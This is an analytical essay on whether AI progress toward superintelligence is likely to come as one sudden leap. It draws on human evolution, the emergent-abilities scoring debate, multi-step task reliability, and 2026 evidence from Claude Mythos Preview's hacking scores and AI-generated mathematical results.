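A small improvement in learning could then have had a large effect. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for ten people on average, counting its inventor. At 95 percent it lasts for twenty, and at 99 percent for a hundred. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, cites experiments by Lewis and Laland in which the value of culture rose steeply as copying became more accurate. One reader objected that some skills are much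 easier to copy than others. Fishing might spread long before house-building, so the total number of skills could rise gradually even if each one spread suddenly.

Yudkowsky replies that culture and intelligence cannot be neatly separated. He thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. He is right that culture needs capable learners. But the more human success comes from sharing knowledge, the weaker the evidence it gives that a better individual brain would bring another leap of the same size.

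The cultural account also makes the leap harder to repeat in AI. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that genes changed slowly, while each brain learned a great deal in a lifetime and lost it at death. Once people could build on what earlier generations had learned, a sudden gain had to follow. AI developers do not discard what their systems learn. Language models learn from text accumulated over thousands of years, and a developer can copy a trained model exactly. Much of the gain that culture brought to humans is therefore available to AI from the start.

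There might still be more to gain from sharing knowledge. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of copies of Einstein who could share complete skills and thoughts, and suggests that humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold for sharing knowledge. He could be right, but human evolution is evidence only of what happened when our ancestors crossed that threshold.

The cultural account is uncertain too. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against assuming that whatever makes modern humans unusual caused their success. Chihuahuas are more docile than wolves, but latent docility in their ancestors did not make them a separate kind of dog. Similarly, large human brains could be partly a result of culture rather than its cause.

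### What natural selection was not selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a different reply in a 2018 essay, which Ngo quotes. Christiano accepts that human abilities rose abruptly but argues that evolution was not selecting for those abilities. Chimpanzees that were slightly better at inventing things or passing on knowledge had few extra offspring. The benefits of shared knowledge go largely to the group, whereas selection acts mostly on individuals. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years.

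AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful. They have a reason to look for such changes early and to sell a weak version of an ability before they can build a strong one. Christiano therefore expects AI's usefulness to improve much more smoothly than technological ability did in evolution. His argument fits AI Impacts' finding that jumps are more common in features that nobody is mainly trying to improve.

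Rohin, a commenter on Ngo's essay, compares this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra. The physicist has learned a lot of mathematics from years of physics and so progresses very quickly in algebra. Someone who measured only the physicist's skill at algebra would see a sudden jump, even though the physicist had been improving steadily at something else. A person who studied algebra from the beginning would improve more gradually.

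Ngo finds the reply plausible but not conclusive, because culture may be of little use to an animal until its memory and social skills are nearly human. In that case, selecting for culture earlier would not have made the change much smoother. In Ngo's rough estimates, there is a 40 percent chance that this limited usefulness is the main reason other species lack advanced culture, a 45 percent chance that Christiano's explanation is, and a 15 percent chance that the main reason is that cultural skills are too complex for those species to acquire.

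A breeding experiment could in principle test whether selecting directly for useful abilities would prevent a jump like the one in human evolution. People would breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seemed closest to building a technological civilization. Rohin expects much smoother progress than in human evolution, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a similar jump. If Ngo is right, AI developers could aim directly at useful abilities and still find that the most important ones arrive together.

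Developers can also miss simple improvements. Ngo's example is neural networks, which many AI researchers dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* highlighted their limits. By the time someone tries such an idea, a hardware overhang may increase its effect. Developers can also train a system for something other than the skills they want. They trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that broader skills would follow, much as selection for survival eventually produced mathematicians.

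Christiano's reply is still stronger for overall usefulness than for any one ability. Companies compare finished systems by what customers can do with them, even when the training task is something else. People can also fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, as Ngo notes, so a system can be valuable long before it can do an entire job, whereas an animal must be able to survive without such help. These conditions make a leap from useless to superhuman less likely, but they do not rule out sudden gains in skills that developers neither measure nor expect.

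### A leap only by evolution's standards

The human lineage's separate history spans seven million years, a little over 1 percent of the time since complex animals became common. If that whole time were compressed into the seventy years since AI became a field of research, the human lineage's share would be less than eleven months. The comparison makes human evolution look like a leap, but there is no reason to think evolutionary time converts into research time at a fixed rate.

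Judged by the number of steps, the evolution of human intelligence looks much more like the sustained model than like Bostrom's scenario, in which one missing insight produces the leap. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. A few hundred thousand generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. Several hundred such mutations could have spread one after another in that time, and many more if they spread simultaneously.

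Even if the rise from chimpanzee to human counts as one leap, it is also a precedent for only part of the distance that a single leap to superintelligence would have to cover. Chalmers's definition of superintelligence requires a gap like the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human. Yudkowsky estimates that it took about fifty million years to get from mouse-level ancestors to humans, roughly seven times as long as the human lineage has been separate from the chimpanzee lineage.

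Human evolution would be a weaker precedent if it had depended on extraordinary luck. The appearance of intelligence on Earth is poor evidence that it evolves easily, because even if it almost never evolves, any observers will be on a planet where it did. Drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky argues that the last stretch, from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, probably did not require such luck. If many people each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock normally takes far longer than that, the few who succeed will have spent about an hour on each lock on average, even if one lock is normally ten times as hard as another. Extremely unlikely steps in evolution should likewise be spread across Earth's history, at intervals of many millions of years. The time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short for such a step to be likely.

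Yudkowsky thinks engineers should be able to cover that stretch as quickly as blind selection did, because they can plan ahead and use designs that evolution can hardly reach, such as freely rotating wheels. This is a reasonable argument that human-level AI is possible, but a weaker one about the order in which abilities will arrive. He compared human intelligence to icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have, but language models learned to write essays and solve algebra problems before anyone had built a machine that could climb and find food as well as a chimpanzee.

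The main gap in human evolution as a precedent for recursive self-improvement is that no animal redesigned its own brain. People invented farming, writing and computers without being able to add neurons or make them faster. Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to expect more from AI, which could use its gains to improve its own design. That feedback would be new, so evolution provides no measure of its strength. In the closest evolutionary parallel, natural selection made every change, but better-organized brains made larger brains worth having, and larger brains may have made further improvements in organization more valuable.

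Human evolution also provides no examples of intelligence above the human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and Yudkowsky infers that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in recent times. The reason could be difficult births or the energy a larger brain needs, neither of which would limit a machine. But it could also be that more intelligence had stopped bringing much benefit. Yudkowsky thinks returns are unlikely to fall sharply just above the human level, given how badly people do at tasks such as multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads. Pocket calculators do far better at that task, but this does not prove that a general improvement in reasoning would bring another gain like the one from chimpanzees to people.

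## Sudden jumps in what AI models can do

Researchers can give a series of AI models the same task and see when they start to succeed, whereas fossils cannot show how abruptly human ancestors gained a skill. Several times since 2020, AI models have seemed to gain an ability all at once. Such a jump would support the single-leap model only if it were very large and were a jump in the AI's ability, not only in its test score or in the consequences of its work.

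### Emergent abilities and the scoring dispute

Language models predict text better as developers train them with more computing power, and this improvement is smooth enough to forecast. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that did not follow this pattern. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers through several tenfold increases in training compute, until a version with 13 billion weights did clearly better.

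Another test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but used about eight times as much training compute, later did better than guessing.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers a simpler explanation, that a steady gain in accuracy per digit can look like a sudden gain in arithmetic when an answer counts only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p and the errors are independent, it gets an L-digit answer right with probability p^L. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 50 to 90 percent raises the score from 3 to 59 percent.

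When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. Testing with more questions also showed that the small models did better than chance, but by too little for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also created "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

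Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains. They thought this was at most part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions. But multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, and when Schaeffer and colleagues instead gave Google's LaMDA models credit for the probability they assigned to the right option, the jumps disappeared.

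Later work found that scoring does not fully explain sudden jumps. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concluded that some abilities appear only once a model's error in predicting text falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains under continuous scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous score.

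As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A developer who trains only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success had risen gradually. No model with fewer than three layers learned the general method, so there was also a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The largest models in these experiments were small by current standards, and the researchers retrained only parts of them from a random start. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

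Every disputed jump, even if real, was in a narrow skill, such as adding longer numbers or answering in a multiple-choice format. Wei and colleagues found that on six such tasks, the models' underlying predictions were improving even while their scores stayed flat. This is some evidence against a hidden leap in general ability.

### Tasks in which every step must succeed

All-or-nothing scoring sometimes reflects the nature of the task. A proof with one unrepaired gap is invalid, and an attack on a computer network may fail if any stage of it fails. In such work, the formula p^L describes how often a model produces something useful. The table is based on the assumptions that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the whole task.

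| Success per step | Task of 10 steps | Task of 50 steps | Task of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 35 percent | 0.5 percent | Almost never |
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 8 percent | Almost never |
| 98 percent | 82 percent | 36 percent | Almost never |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 61 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 95 percent | 61 percent |

On the 50-step task, raising the success rate per step from 95 to 99 percent raises success on the whole task from 8 to 61 percent. If the error rate per step halved every six months, that improvement would take about fourteen months of steady progress. Someone who tried the model only at the beginning and end of that period would find that a nearly useless system had become useful.

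The model's error rate falls fivefold, from 5 in 100 steps to 1 in 100. The longest task it completes at least half the time also grows about fivefold, from 13 steps to 68. Its success rate on any one task soon approaches 100 percent, so further gains have to come from longer tasks.

Real errors are not independent, and some can be repaired. An agent that notices and repairs half its mistakes does as well as one that makes half as many. If a human supervisor makes the repairs, an agent with 95 percent reliability per step needs help two or three times in a 50-step task, on average, and one with 99 percent reliability needs it about once in every two tasks. The need for help falls fivefold, without any sharp threshold. Jumps in ability are therefore most sudden when AI works alone. They are also more sudden for one task than for a whole job, because a job contains tasks of many lengths that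 become possible at different times.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before models with similar hacking skills became common. The company described the model's hacking skills as a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence and distinguishes finding flaws in software from exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

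The evidence for a jump in exploitation is good. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had judged the two models equal, partly because they used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

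The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws disclosed at 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage is probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

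The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them fits the threshold effect. Many copies of a model can search for flaws separately, and one success is enough, but an exploit often requires a chain of steps that all work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a similar contrast between the model's "continued improvement" on separate hacking challenges and its "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. Fox also interprets the model's hacking ability as a dangerous threshold effect in *5 Takes on Mythos*.

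In one of the institute's simulations, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model scored zero out of ten. The other models may still have a weaker form of this ability, because a model with a true success rate of 5 percent would fail all ten attempts 60 percent of the time. A short test can miss a weak ability, as happened with GPT-3's arithmetic.

Mythos Preview also stood out on general ability. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models gained 15.7 points a year before Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic estimated that they gained 67.4 points a year from that model on, 4.28 times the earlier rate. At that rate, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were worth more than eight months of earlier progress. Todd put the gain at about six months. The 4.28 figure depends almost entirely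 on a single model, and it falls to 1.86 if the change of pace began one model earlier, with Claude Opus 4.5.

There are several possible explanations:

- **Chance or catching up.** Anthropic's earlier models had lagged on the index. An outside estimate put Mythos Preview roughly on the trend for the whole industry. Todd treated this as a second measurement, but a reader pointed out that it only converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale. The same gain can be a jump for one company and ordinary progress for the field.
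- **More training compute.** Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. An unusually large training run brings future progress forward, but a company cannot keep increasing compute at that rate.
- **Tuning to benchmarks.** Anthropic's index includes internal tests, and the company may have optimized its models for them. This cannot easily explain the jump in exploitation, which also appeared on tests that other organisations designed.
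- **General skills for long tasks.** A model that learns to plan and correct its errors might suddenly handle tasks of almost any length. The same reader objected that junior programmers who can manage a project of several weeks cannot automatically lead one that lasts years.
- **Help from AI.** Todd cites an estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive, which would speed up overall progress by only about 20 percent. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but kept the details secret.

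Todd considered the first two the most plausible. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. A new insight that improved every kind of model should have helped Opus 4.7 too, unless it came too late for that model's training. This makes an explanation specific to Mythos Preview, such as its size, more likely. However, METR later assessed Anthropic and found faster progress across several models, so a one-off jump probably doesn't fully explain the change.

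### The mathematical results of 2026

The most dramatic change of 2026 was in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December, djbinder (2026) counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved. In the previous six months, 32 had been, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's Claude models.

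METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), written in August by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, uses public records to check whether the pace of discovery has changed. They found that the discovery of software flaws had accelerated sharply. For instance, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Discoveries in mathematics had probably accelerated too, but this was hard to measure. AI had helped solve only three problems from five well-known lists, three of which include the Riemann hypothesis.

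Cunningham and Rush saw no clear acceleration in the third category, more efficient algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, was still gaining about 50 Elo points a year. They suggest that people may have spent more on searching for software flaws, or that AI companies may keep improvements to their algorithms secret. The second possibility matters for recursive self-improvement because those are the improvements that would feed back into AI.

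One of their series, the exponent of matrix multiplication, changed abruptly soon afterwards. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with the size of the tables. Its best known value fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but only to 2.3713 by 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, and in November it published a proof that no lower value is possible. The drop to 2.25 equals about a thousand years of progress at the average pace from 1990 to 2024, or about fifteen years at the average pace from 1969 to 2024.

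A jump of a thousand years in a result does not require a comparable jump in the system that found it. An open problem is an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, because a model that gets most of the way to a proof may leave no public trace. djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. By mid-2025, models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A system that kept improving past that level would eventually solve problems that professionals had failed to solve, but until then its progress would not show in the list of open problems.

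Another reason OpenAI produced so many results is that it could try a model on thousands of problems. On 6 October, the company released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent covered special cases. The average result took about three hours of the computing that OpenAI's top subscription ordinarily provides, and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. When a model improves, its developer can try it on every problem in the subject within days, whereas a mathematician who became slightly more capable might solve one more problem.

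The model solved about 9 percent of the problems. In the 50-step example, that would correspond to a little over 95 percent success per step, and halving the error rate would raise the share of completed tasks to about 30 percent. Real problems vary too much in length and difficulty for this to be a forecast. But a low success rate across thousands of problems is what one would expect from a system that has just become able to solve the easier ones. A system far beyond human mathematicians should have solved a larger share.

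Some of the proofs also combine existing ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a trick from his papers appeared in the solutions to two very different problems. One paper in the October release proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a result that another contributor, Tim Santens, had considered "complete science fiction". According to Leech and colleagues, that paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Wide knowledge and long chains of reliable reasoning could account for such results without any new kind of intelligence. But these are only a few examples, and finding the right combination may have been the hardest part.

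Only 21 percent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples and the rest were general proofs, so the results were not mostly lucky searches for exceptions. A threshold also doesn't explain why models reached this level so soon. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares how well straight lines and accelerating curves fit four measures of ability, including an index of mathematics tests. Three of the four, including the mathematics index, show strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Mathematical ability was most likely rising faster than before when it crossed the threshold.

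The number of unsolved problems also limits how long a burst of solutions can last. If AI kept resolving 32 of the top 100 problems every six months, the list would run out within about a year, because people had already solved some before 2026. The count would then stop rising even if the models continued to improve. It would slow earlier if the remaining problems were harder.

### Months ahead of trend and a thousandfold leap

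Comparing these jumps with the single-leap model requires a rate of progress, so the table uses two assumed rates, a threefold and a tenfold gain in ability each year. The general estimate for Mythos Preview is six to just over eight months of progress in two months, which puts the model four to seven months ahead.

| Advance | Time ahead of trend | Extra gain at threefold a year | Extra gain at tenfold a year |
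|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, exploiting flaws | 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Mythos Preview, general ability | 4 to 7 months | 1.4- to 1.9-fold | 2.2- to 3.8-fold |
| Mythos Preview, exploiting flaws | 7 months | 1.9-fold | 3.8-fold |
| The same, at the top of the confidence interval | 13 months | 3.3-fold | 12-fold |

At these rates, a thousandfold leap equals roughly three to six years of progress, and even the largest figure in the table is far below that. The jump to Mythos Preview was also much smaller than the large jumps AI Impacts found in earlier technologies.

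Nobody has published a smooth measure of the ability behind the mathematical results, so there is no comparable figure for them, and the jump there could have been larger. But a leap to superintelligence should appear across nearly all intellectual work at once, and publicly reported results were uneven even among technical fields. In Epoch AI's November tests of ordinary research and analysis, the best models still fell short of what Epoch AI expects from its staff.

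Gradual gains could still have sudden effects on AI research. Suppose a research project has 50 steps and nobody is available to correct mistakes. An agent that succeeds at 95 percent of steps finishes one project in thirteen, and one that succeeds at 99 percent finishes three in five. Within about a year, a laboratory could go from rightly considering its agents too unreliable to work alone to giving them whole projects. The feedback from AI to AI research would strengthen abruptly, even though no single improvement was large.

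That burst would itself be limited, because once an agent finishes 61 percent of such projects, perfect reliability could raise the number it completes by only about two-thirds. Further acceleration would require longer projects, better ideas or faster experiments, each of which could have diminishing returns. Developers could anticipate part of the change by tracking errors per step, which fall steadily in this example even while the agent still finishes very few projects.
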